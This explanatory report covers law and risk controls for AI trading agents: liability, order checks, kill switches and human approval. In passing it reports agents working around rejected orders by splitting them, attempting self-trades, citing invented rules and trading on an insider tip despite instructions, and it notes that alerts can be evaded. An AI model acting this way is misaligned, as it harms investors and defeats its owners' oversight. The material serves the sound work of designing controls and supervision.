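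With a retail agent, the broker tries to make the customer responsible through its terms. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. Such terms can help decide who bears a loss, but in the EU a firm cannot use a contract to transfer the duties it owes its regulator.

A dispute might arise from the earlier instruction to buy 300 shares of ROAR after a 2% fall. Suppose the price falls, recovers and falls again, and the agent buys 600 shares when the owner wanted only 300. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that courts or regulators would be very unlikely to treat an agent's trades as invalid, so the owner probably has to pay for all 600. The owner might then blame the AI company for the misreading, the harness's developer for not showing the model its earlier purchase, or the broker for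 not warning about a repeated order.

Deciding between them would require the owner's exact words, the data the model saw, the model's version and any warnings from the broker. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told Adoni that the answer may depend on whether anyone can reconstruct these events. The broker has the order records and the AI company has the conversation, but perhaps nobody has both. Aristidou also thinks that DORA, an EU law on financial firms' resilience to computer failures and attacks, would require brokers to assess the connector and the suppliers behind it.

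### Why trading is not high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses and imposes strict duties on those it classes as high-risk. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, high-risk uses are those on a list of activities that can threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The financial uses on the list are assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, where an error can deny someone a loan or cover. Trading is not listed, so a trading agent that controls someone's savings is not high-risk under the Act, even though a simple credit-scoring program can be.

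There is a reasonable case for leaving trading off the AI Act's high-risk list, since MiFID II already regulates firms' algorithms and a second set of duties would overlap with it. The case is weaker for retail agents, which MiFID II may not fully cover. The list is reviewed annually, and Aristidou expects lawmakers to reconsider if agents cause serious damage across the market. The Act's transparency rules still generally require that people be able to tell when they are interacting directly with an AI system.

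### The United States and the unanswered letter

American regulators rely mainly on rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, repeats in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its rules and the securities laws still apply to firms using generative AI. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton concludes that firms have no "GenAI made me do it" defence. Its *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) gives the example of BlueCrest Capital, which the Securities and Exchange Commission charged with failing to disclose that an algorithm managed a large part of its clients' money and was doing worse than its human traders.

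These laws might also apply to an agent's developer. A broker is someone in the business of trading securities for others, and an investment adviser is someone in the business of giving paid advice on securities. Debevoise thinks the developer could need to register as either, depending on what the product does. A startup that sells a stock-picking agent would find this hard to dispute, but a company that sells a general assistant has a better argument that it is in neither business.

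SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of "the tools that they deploy". That principle clearly covers an agent that a broker builds and offers in its own app. The blogger elmerdata.ai points out in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) that it does not settle who deployed an outside agent, because the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects them.

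Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of Congress raised this problem with the SEC in a letter on June 23, 2026. The letter repeats almost word for word the disclaimer about outside agents in Robinhood's terms, though it does not name the company. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) also links the letter to Robinhood's launch the month before.

The letter contains 13 questions. The lawmakers asked whether using a third-party agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations to the customer, and when an agent or its developer would have to register. They also asked whether the SEC had formally approved any agent service, whether it had required limits on funding or order size, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, which it had withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in the predictive software that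 brokers and advisers use.

The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by August 13, and none appears to have followed. This is weak evidence of the SEC's position, because the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately. But without a public reply, the brokers' own terms are the most explicit statement of who is responsible.

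### The United Kingdom and India

British brokers must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, argues that brokers will have to consider whether supporting AI agents does this. This is an awkward question because many of the agents tested so far lost money or did worse than the market. Carolan also identifies a conflict of interest, because a broker that charges for each trade benefits from an agent that trades around the clock. A broker that supports a particular assistant may also seem to have approved it, which could expose the broker to claims if the assistant fails.

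Nikhil Rathi, the head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has said that accountability must remain clear when people use agents. The FCA has not yet turned this into rules for trading agents, and Adoni found no direct reference to such agents in the Mills Review, the FCA's July 2026 report on AI in finance. Carolan describes a "know your agent" framework from a paper on payments that the FCA's head of innovation co-wrote. Under it, a firm would establish whom an agent acts for, what it may do, what records exist and who is liable, although settling liability would still require a rule or an agreement.

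India has more specific rules for retail customers, which the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued in a February 2025 circular on safer participation of retail investors in algorithmic trading. They took full effect in April 2026. The rules treat the broker as the principal and an outside algorithm supplier as the broker's agent in the legal sense, so the broker must handle customers' complaints about the algorithm. The exchange has to approve each algorithm that a broker offers, and the orders carry a tag that identifies the algorithm. Customers who write their own algorithms need to register them only above ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges.

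SEBI also distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and reproduce, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is hidden. The supplier of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the supplier has to register the algorithm again.

Under India's rules, a commercial agent built on a language model seems to be a black box, since its customers cannot see how it decides and may not get the same trade twice. Its supplier may be unable to comply fully because the AI company can update the model without explaining what changed. The rules are also unclear about a customer who gives a general assistant written instructions. The customer might count as the author of a slow algorithm that needs no registration, or as the user of a black box whose supplier never registered. India's rules are clearer than American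 ones about the broker's responsibility, but they still assume that someone can identify the algorithm and its author.

### Acts that nobody intended

Even when it is clear who answers for an agent, an offence may require intent. Suppose a fund's agent finds an email about an unannounced merger in the fund's files and buys the target company's shares, much as GPT-4 traded on a tip in the 2023 experiment. Nobody at the fund had read the email or told the agent to use it.

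The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which prohibits trading on inside information, could apply to this trade. A regulator seeking a fine does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. In the 2009 *Spector Photo Group* case, decided under an earlier version of the law, the EU's Court of Justice held that an insider who trades while possessing inside information is presumed to have used it, though the insider can rebut this. The fund controls the files and the agent, so it is natural to say that the fund possessed the information.

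Others see a gap in the EU's insider-dealing rules. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that the EU wrote these rules for human decisions and conventional automated systems, and that it is uncertain to whom the law should attribute information when a self-learning algorithm trades on it. The gap is wider for an agent's private owner, because the prohibition applies to people who are not insiders by position only if they know, or ought to know, that the information is inside information. An owner whose agent found a leaked document overnight may not know the document exists.

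Whether an agent's trades count as manipulation can also depend on intent. Suppose an agent places an order to buy 5,000 shares of ROAR, waits for other traders to raise their bids, sells its own 300 shares to them and cancels the large order. In the EU, orders that give a false signal about demand can be manipulation whatever the trader intended. US futures law calls this tactic spoofing and defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Securities fraud in the US generally requires intent or recklessness, and EU countries have to make market abuse a crime only when it is serious and intentional. An EU regulator could therefore penalise conduct that a US prosecutor could not prove was an offence.

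Prosecutors can still look for intent in what the owner did. An instruction to maximise profit while avoiding detection, like the one in *ReguSim*, would be damaging evidence. An owner who watched an agent spoof in tests and then gave it real money could be reckless. The agent's written reasons are less useful, since agents in DX Terminal Pro often cited rules they had made up. A firm may also be at fault for failing to monitor its agent, and Aristidou told Adoni that "The AI did it" does not excuse inadequate surveillance.

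None of this helps much with collusion that arises without an agreement, as in Dou and colleagues' simulations. Competition law generally requires an agreement or some other coordination between firms, so investors could lose money to such collusion without any firm committing an offence.

The opposite danger is that the law punishes firms that took every reasonable precaution. The Market Abuse Regulation already protects a company that kept inside information from the person who made the trading decision, but this defence assumes that a human made it. Poelzig and Dittrich explore whether courts could extend it into a "compliance by design" defence for companies and individuals that use AI. Without such a defence, a fund that took the precaution of keeping confidential files from its agent could be treated like one that gave its agent access to everything.

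A generous defence would leave the loss with the people who sold their shares to the agent just before the merger. The defence would be easier to justify if the fund had to show that its software had kept the inside information from the agent. An instruction in the prompt not to use such information should not be enough, because GPT-4 still sometimes traded on an insider tip when its instructions strongly discouraged it.

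## Limits that stop an order before it reaches the market

A fund can write in its agent's prompt that no order may exceed $50,000, or it can have its order software reject anything larger. A model can misread or ignore the written limit, but the software will block larger orders as long as it values them correctly and the agent can't change the setting. A software check that can stop an order before it reaches the market is called a pre-trade control. Regulators wrote their rules on these controls for human traders and conventional algorithms. Most of the rules also apply to language models, but they don't fully cover agents that can retry a rejected order.

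### One faulty order and five checks

In the EU, Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets out the required controls. ESMA counts five. Under RTS 6, each firm sets its own thresholds, so suppose a fund has chosen the ones in the table below. Its manager tells the agent to buy $15,000 of ROAR, about 300 shares at $49, but the agent enters 15,000 as the number of shares. It also offers $54 a share to make sure the order fills quickly.

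| Control | What it limits | The fund's limit | The agent's order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Distance from the current price ($48.95) | 5%, so at most $51.40 | $54.00 | Blocked |
| Maximum order value | Cost of one order | $50,000 | $810,000 | Blocked |
| Maximum order volume | Shares in one order | 2,000 | 15,000 | Blocked |
| Maximum messages | Orders submitted, changed or cancelled | 60 a minute | 1 | Passed |
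| Repeated-execution throttle | Trades by one strategy before a person must re-enable it | 5 | 0 so far | Passed |

Any one of the price, value and volume checks would have stopped this order, but they catch different mistakes. An order for 100 shares at $2,000 each is small in volume but costs $200,000. An order for 10,000 shares at ten cents each costs only $1,000 but may be for more shares than anyone wants to sell.

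The other two controls catch errors that repeat. Suppose the agent gets the size right but fails to record its purchases, so it buys another 300 shares every minute. Each order costs about $14,700 and passes the price, value and volume checks, and one message a minute is far below the limit. Only the throttle stops the agent, after five purchases worth about $73,500 in total. If the agent instead changes the price of a waiting order ten times a second, no order executes, so the throttle never triggers, but the message limit stops the agent after six seconds. Cancellations also count as messages, so the fund needs another way to withdraw orders once the agent reaches the limit.

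ESMA expects firms to base their thresholds on data and to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on. A firm can often work out the largest order that a conventional algorithm's rules allow, but a language model could submit an order of any size the order tool accepts. Because the agent's past orders are a poor guide to how bad its worst order could be, the fund should base its limits on how much it can afford to lose.

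### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can still send the order. ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. Under Article 15, a firm may release an order stopped by a hard block in exceptional circumstances if its risk managers verify the trade and a designated person authorises it. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* criticised firms whose systems warned about bond orders above a threshold but did not stop them.

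Citigroup's trading error of May 2, 2022 shows that a warning may achieve little. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of an index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software prepared orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but the outside price feed used to calculate it was unavailable, so the software used a price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

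A pop-up then listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. Hard blocks, set at $2 billion or 200 million shares for each stock, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders averaged about $670 million, so most could pass a $2 billion limit. The trader clicked "OK" on a final pop-up that correctly showed their total value as $196 billion.

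Later checks blocked or suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and another British regulator, the PRA, fined it £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Share prices in several European countries fell sharply for a few minutes during the selling, an episode known as the Nordic flash crash. In response, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, and ESMA's 2026 guidance draws on their findings.

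The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the error. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examiners' findings at American brokers, reports that some firms similarly lack adequate procedures for returning temporarily raised credit limits to their old values.

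An agent could read all 711 warnings. But a soft block works by making someone stop and think, which is why ESMA recommends that overriding one take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. This takes an agent almost no effort, and an agent that confused dollars with shares the first time may well do so again. A soft block therefore protects much less when the agent decides whether to override it, as a Robinhood agent can if its owner has not asked to approve trades.

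### Orders that pass one at a time

Suppose the fund's software rejects the agent's order for 15,000 shares of ROAR. The agent doesn't know that it confused dollars with shares, so it lowers its price to $49 and keeps halving the order until one goes through. Orders for 15,000, 7,500 and 3,750 shares exceed the volume limit. An order for 1,875 shares would cost $91,875, which exceeds the value limit. The fifth attempt, for 937 shares, costs $45,913 and passes. Sixteen orders of that size would buy almost all of the 15,000 shares. The agent could do this without intending to evade a control, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from working around error messages.

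The repeated-execution throttle would stop the agent after five purchases, but by then it would have spent about $230,000 when told to spend $15,000. ESMA says traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. It expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the whole order (the parent) as well as to the smaller orders that carry it out (its children), and to check that the children never add up to more than the parent.

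With an agent, the fund also has to decide what counts as the parent order. If the software uses the agent's mistaken figure of 15,000 shares, it will block that order but may treat each later attempt as a new, smaller parent order. If it records the manager's instruction as a $15,000 limit, it will reject even the first order for 937 shares. The software can set such a limit only when the instruction contains a number, so it would have nothing to compare the orders with if an owner asked for "some ROAR while it's cheap".

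Split orders can also defeat a price collar that moves with the market. If each of 20 purchases raises the price by 1%, they can all pass a collar set 5% above the latest price, yet the price ends up 22% higher. One remedy, which FINRA lists among its examples of good practice, is to compare the price of each child order with the market price when the first child order was sent.

Article 15 requires firms to count every order sent to a trading venue towards their limits, but an order that the firm's own software blocks is never sent, so the agent's four failed attempts might not count towards anything. ESMA does ask firms to record how often each control triggers and to plan how they will respond if one triggers repeatedly. A firm might phone a person who hits a limit four times in a day, but an agent can do so in a few seconds, so the response has to be automatic. Suspending an agent after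 a single rejection would probably be impractical, because the software in *ReguSim* rejected between 9% and 19% of the orders from current models. Suspending it after several rejections of the same instruction would stop the halving and interrupt trading less often.

### A router that lost count

Knight Capital, an American market maker, suffered the best-known failure of this kind on August 1, 2012. It was installing new software on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician forgot to copy the new software to one server. That server still had an abandoned program on it, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on.

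The old program originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest the rest. When 212 small retail orders reached the eighth server, the program kept sending child orders for each one even after it was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. In 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, an average of almost 1.9 million shares for each retail order. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

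Knight had several checks on orders before they reached its router, but too few on the orders the router sent out. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One account that collected unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to the software that sent orders. Staff could watch the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but it did not display the limits or generate automatic alerts.

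A trading agent can lose count in a similar way. Suppose it orders 300 shares of ROAR and the connection fails after the broker accepts the order but before the agent hears back. If the agent concludes that the order failed, it may send it again, and each copy looks harmless on its own. The harness can prevent this by checking the broker's records before every retry and giving each instruction a unique number, so that the broker can reject a second order with the same number. Knight's case also shows that the final check belongs after the last piece of software that can split or repeat an order, because a limit inside the agent's order tool will not catch a mistake made further along.

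### The American rule

The SEC penalised Knight under the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it had adopted in 2010. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), is less specific about controls than Article 15.

| | RTS 6, Article 15 | Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the controls | Firms that trade algorithmically | Brokers with access to an exchange or similar venue |
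| Price and size | Price collars, maximum value and maximum volume | "Appropriate price or size parameters" |
| Repeated orders | A throttle on repeated executions | Rejection of orders that appear to be duplicates |
| Messages | A maximum number | No specific limit |
| Total exposure | Market and credit risk limits for the firm, and for clients where appropriate | Credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker |

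The American rule applies whether a person, a conventional algorithm or a language model produced the order, so a broker does not have to decide whether an agent's orders count as algorithmic trading. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. A customer's harness may have its own limits, but the broker cannot rely on them instead. The same principle makes sense for any agent, because a limit in a settings file that the agent can edit is little better than one in its prompt.

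The duplicate check might have helped the owner whose agent bought 300 shares of ROAR at noon and another 300 after the price fell again at two, depending on how far back the broker looks. A one-minute check would miss the second purchase, while a check covering the whole day would catch it but also block customers who really wanted to buy twice.

### Two Claude models with lawful tasks

Order checks can also stop an agent from breaking market rules by accident. In *TradeGauntlet*, published in November 2026, Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each lasting 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. It had to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions and act as a market maker in the rest. Some prompts included a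 one-sentence reminder about conduct.

The researchers compared sessions with and without order checks. The basic checks rejected a limit order if it was more than twice the size typically on offer at the best prices, if it would have spread the agent's orders over a third price level on one side, or if it would have traded with one of the agent's own waiting orders. A stricter version also capped the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side. Separate software raised an alert when it detected a suspicious pattern, including some that resemble spoofing.

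Every alert came from an agent trading with itself while making a market, for example by offering to sell at $49.10 and then sending an order to buy at $49.20. No shares change owner, but the trade adds to the reported volume and can mislead other traders. The table compares market-making results without checks and with the stricter checks. Fills are the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold.

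| Model and prompt | Sessions with an alert, no checks | Sessions with an alert, stricter checks | Average fills, no checks | Average fills, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

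The written reminder reduced Sonnet's self-trades considerably but did not eliminate them. With Haiku, it had no detectable effect on alerts and reduced fills by 2.8 lots. The checks eliminated self-trades in both models.

The stricter checks reduced Sonnet's fills by an average of 3.2 lots, or about 15%. Most of that reduction probably came from rules other than the one against self-trades. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule about a third price level, 16 would have traded with the agent's own orders, and nine exceeded the cap on total size. A broker that blocked only self-trades might therefore keep most of the benefit and lose fewer fills, though the study did not test the checks separately.

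The checks made some alerts impossible to trigger, so zero alerts does not show that the agents had started to comply. The checks rejected every order that would have caused a self-trade, so the self-trade alert could not go off whatever the agent tried to do. One alert for large orders could not go off either, because it required waiting orders of at least three times the typical size on offer, and the stricter checks allowed no more than twice that size. If 10 lots were typically on offer, the agent could have at most 20 waiting, but the alert required 30.

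The 16 rejections are better evidence of Sonnet's behavior because they show that it still attempted self-trades. A broker should therefore record attempted orders as well as completed ones. The alerts covered only four order patterns, none of which would reveal insider dealing or a false report to the owner. Nandi and colleagues also found that strategies designed to evade the alerts could succeed.

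The study tested two models from one company in a simple market, and 7% to 8% of the sessions were incomplete because the model gave an unreadable reply. The study would be easy to extend, since all the sessions together cost $18.60.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

A firm needs a way to stop everything when the checks fail, so Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. ESMA explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the function need not be a single button, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any group of them. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket and finished more than three minutes after first noticing a problem.

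Cancelling orders does not close positions. Suppose the fund uses its kill switch after the agent's fifth purchase of 937 shares. This cancels the remaining orders, but the fund still owns about $230,000 of ROAR. If the price then falls 4%, the fund loses about $9,200, compared with $600 on the $15,000 position it wanted. Selling everything at once would cost about $1,600 in market impact, according to the formula in Xue's simulator, if 100,000 shares change hands in that period.

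A kill switch that cancels every open order can make a position riskier. An automatic exit, like those that would have reduced losses in DXAP, may be an order waiting at the exchange, and cancelling it would leave the position unprotected. A leveraged position could then stay open until it is liquidated.

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to plan how they will manage the orders and positions that remain. An owner using an agent also needs to decide in advance whether to keep the protective orders, who will close the positions, and how quickly. The agent should not close the positions if its own mistakes caused the shutdown.

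Knight's case shows why firms should make these decisions before an emergency. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff, who tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

### Losses within the limits

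Suppose an agent has a $10,000 account and a limit of $2,000 per order. It buys $2,000 of stock and sells it again 20 times a day, and it has no skill, so on average it loses what it pays in fees and slippage. If each round trip costs 20 basis points, it loses $4 each time and $80 a day. After 60 trading days it has lost $4,800, almost half the account, although every order was a reasonable size at a reasonable price. The repeated-execution throttle won't prevent this if the owner has set it high enough for a strategy meant to trade 20 times a day.

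A cap on trade size did not prevent widespread losses in DX Terminal Pro, where the median account lost about half its money.

A limit on accumulated losses would help more. If the owner's software stopped the agent after a 10% loss, the agent in the example would stop after 13 days. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies that lost too much. But neither Article 15 nor Rule 15c3-5 specifically requires a loss limit for a customer's account. The financial controls in Rule 15c3-5 are meant to limit the broker's own exposure, and a customer who slowly loses their own cash doesn't threaten the broker.

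Order checks also cannot detect why an agent is trading. A purchase based on a leaked merger document or a fake headline can pass them if its price and size are ordinary. An order for the wrong company with a similar name can also pass, unless the owner has listed the shares the agent may trade.

Limits on single accounts will miss herding too, because 1,000 agents that each sell 20 shares all stay well within them. A broker could detect the combined sale of 20,000 shares by adding up its customers' orders in each stock, and Article 15 already calls for limits on a firm's exposure to individual instruments where appropriate. Acting on the total is harder, because if the broker blocks further sales at a threshold, the customers whose agents were slowest must keep a falling stock. A price collar can also keep customers from selling during a crash, when the only buyers may be offering less than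 its lower limit.

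## What human supervisors can and cannot do

A supervisor who knows what the owner wants might question a trade that passes every order check, if they see it in time. A supervisor can approve each order before the agent sends it (often called "human in the loop"), watch the agent trade and intervene, or set limits in advance and review the results later.

| | What the supervisor must know | How long they have | What they can still change |
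|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each order | The owner's aim, current holdings, the price and the cost | Until the price moves or the reason for the trade expires | Anything about the order |
| Watching and intervening | What the agent normally does and what it holds now | Seconds or minutes, while the agent may keep trading | Waiting and future orders, but completed trades only by trading again |
| Setting limits, then reviewing | How much the owner can afford to lose and, later, what the agent did | Hours or days | The limits, the instructions and whether the agent continues |

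Suppose an agent orders 15,000 shares of ROAR instead of $15,000 worth, and no order check catches the mistake. An approver who notices it can correct the order at no cost. Someone watching the account may notice only after the order fills, and must then sell the extra shares at whatever price buyers offer. Someone who reviews the trades weekly can only prevent the agent from repeating the mistake.

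### The work of approving everything

The agents in DX Terminal Pro took about 300,000 actions in 21 days. If a supervisor spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours. Finishing within the same 21 days would require about 21 people working 40-hour weeks, with about five on duty at any moment, day and night.

Five reviewers could handle ten actions a minute, which was the agents' average rate. But during the rush into FEET, agents made 441 purchases in one minute. Reviewing those as they arrived would have taken about 220 people, and five people would have needed 44 minutes to review them all.

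Approval also misses failures to act, because an agent that ignores an instruction to sell produces no order to approve. Barton and colleagues count 7.5 million decisions in the same period, including decisions to do nothing. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would have required about 124 people working around the clock.

The work looks much lighter if owners review only their own agents. The average account took about 86 actions in three weeks, or four a day, which is two minutes of work. But the agents made a decision about every five minutes at all hours, so an owner who sleeps for eight hours would miss about a third of the requests. Missing a purchase request may do no harm, but missing a sale request could leave the owner holding a falling token, so an owner who requires approval for purchases should probably let the agent reduce its positions without asking.

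### What the regulators ask for

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum that having a person check everything agents do would probably be unrealistic. Her remark covered shopping agents as well as trading agents. The published speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), gives no specific reason, but Adoni reports that she cited the speed of agentic trading in the discussion afterwards. Industry participants had told the Bank much the same in February, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

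For today's language-model agents, the number of orders and the unsocial hours are bigger obstacles to human review than speed. Most DXAP agents ran at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, and the two agents with memory in Yu and colleagues' tests took almost nine minutes to get from a decision to a trade, so a person could often answer in time. But Breeden was also describing where markets may be heading, and review will become harder if agents get faster.

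Breeden suggested considering guardrails for the whole market, similar to kill switches or circuit breakers (automatic pauses when prices move too far). At the same forum, Adrian (2026) warned that these tools may be less effective in private or fragmented markets. In crypto, for example, the same coin trades on many exchanges, and nobody can pause them all.

FINRA's position may seem the opposite of Breeden's. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists agents that act without human approval among the risks to investors and markets. It also warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their many steps can make results hard to trace. In January, FINRA added that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that normal supervision relies on.

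But FINRA asks firms to consider where to have a human in the loop, which implies that some actions will not have one. It also suggests tracking agents' actions and restricting what they can do. Neither document creates new rules or sets a minimum level of oversight for agents that execute trades. The two positions are therefore compatible, but they leave open which actions need a person. FINRA's concern about authority is a good guide to deciding this. For example, an agent asked only to analyse a portfolio might sell part of it, and a limit on order size would not prevent that.

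After its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, called for what Carolan describes as "the right level of human oversight", the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on November 24, 2026, setting out its expectations for companies that develop or deploy agents. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. They must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

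The FCA also wants clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). Its Mills Review had recommended in July that consumers be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. The FCA's approach depends more on limits set in advance and on a firm that can step in, and it does not appear to require a person to approve each trade.

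The Bank of England and the FCA asked 105 British firms detailed questions about AI agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. About 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need approval for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring. A lack of monitoring is a weak point for firms that rely on limits on what agents can do instead of human approval.

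### When approval is worth the delay

Human approval is most worthwhile for large, infrequent trades. Suppose a proper review takes five minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $5. If 1% of orders contain a serious mistake, each mistake costs 5% of the order's value, and the reviewer catches half of them, a review saves an average of 0.025% of the order's value. That is 25 cents on a $1,000 order and $50 on a $200,000 order, and the review breaks even at $20,000. As with other size limits, the threshold should apply to the combined value of related orders.

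The delay matters only if the reason for the trade expires quickly. An agent that expects to gain 20 basis points over the next few minutes may lose the whole opportunity, but a pension fund that rebalances every quarter loses almost nothing. An approval should have a price limit and an expiry time. If an owner approves buying 300 shares of ROAR at up to $49.10 for the next ten minutes, the agent cannot use that approval to pay $52 in the afternoon.

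Some evidence suggests that fast trades are not worth protecting from delay. Barton and colleagues report that DXAP positions held for less than an hour had a median return of -0.15% of the account, compared with +0.23% for those held for at least a day. But liquidations and stops close losing positions early, so the positions that last a day are partly the ones that went well, and the comparison doesn't show that slowing an agent down would make it profitable.

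A bigger problem is that approvers may stop checking. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily "automation bias". In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Approving orders is a different task, but Citigroup's trader also overrode 711 warnings at once. No published study appears to have measured how often owners reject the trades their agents propose, or whether they reject the right ones.

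If 1% of proposed orders are faulty, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time, so a high approval rate doesn't show that approvers catch mistakes. A firm can test them by occasionally showing them a faulty order that its software will never send, even if they approve it. If an approver accepts 12 out of 20 such orders, the firm should not count on approval to catch real mistakes.

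An approver who sees only the agent's summary may miss an error such as confusing dollars with shares, because the summary will repeat it. The harness should instead use the broker's data to calculate the total cost, the resulting position and its share of the account, and show these figures beside the owner's original instruction.

### Five seconds for the alert

EU firms that trade algorithmically must monitor their systems whether or not someone approves the orders. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires them to monitor all algorithmic trading under their trading code, including their clients', in real time whenever they are sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both do this monitoring, and the firm's systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

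The five-second limit applies only to the software. After the alert, the firm must act "as soon as possible", which may include withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Suppose an agent starts buying $14,700 of ROAR every ten seconds. The alert arrives five seconds after the first purchase, and a supervisor takes another 90 seconds to open the account, decide that the alarm is real and stop the agent. By then the agent has made ten purchases worth $147,000. A throttle that allowed only five purchases would have halved that total, so fast errors need an automatic stop that acts before a person can respond.

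After the automatic stop, the supervisor must find out whether the alarm was false, which pending orders protect existing positions, and whether other agents have the same fault. The supervisor must also decide whether to sell what the agent bought. These judgments benefit from a few minutes' thought. RTS 6 also requires that regulators and exchanges be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, since a fault may be affecting other traders.

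Alerts help only if someone reads them. Before the market opened on the day of Knight Capital's failure, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with the abandoned program. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A retail owner who gets a phone notification for every trade might not read them either.

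Unexpected activity is also hard to define for a language model, because its trades follow no fixed rule. Software can still check conditions that should always hold, such as whether the harness's record of positions matches the broker's and whether each position has its protective order. During the two days when DXAP's harness left 24 of 35 positions unprotected, such a check could have raised an alert within seconds. Since DXAP positions typically lasted about two hours, there would usually have been time to add the missing orders.

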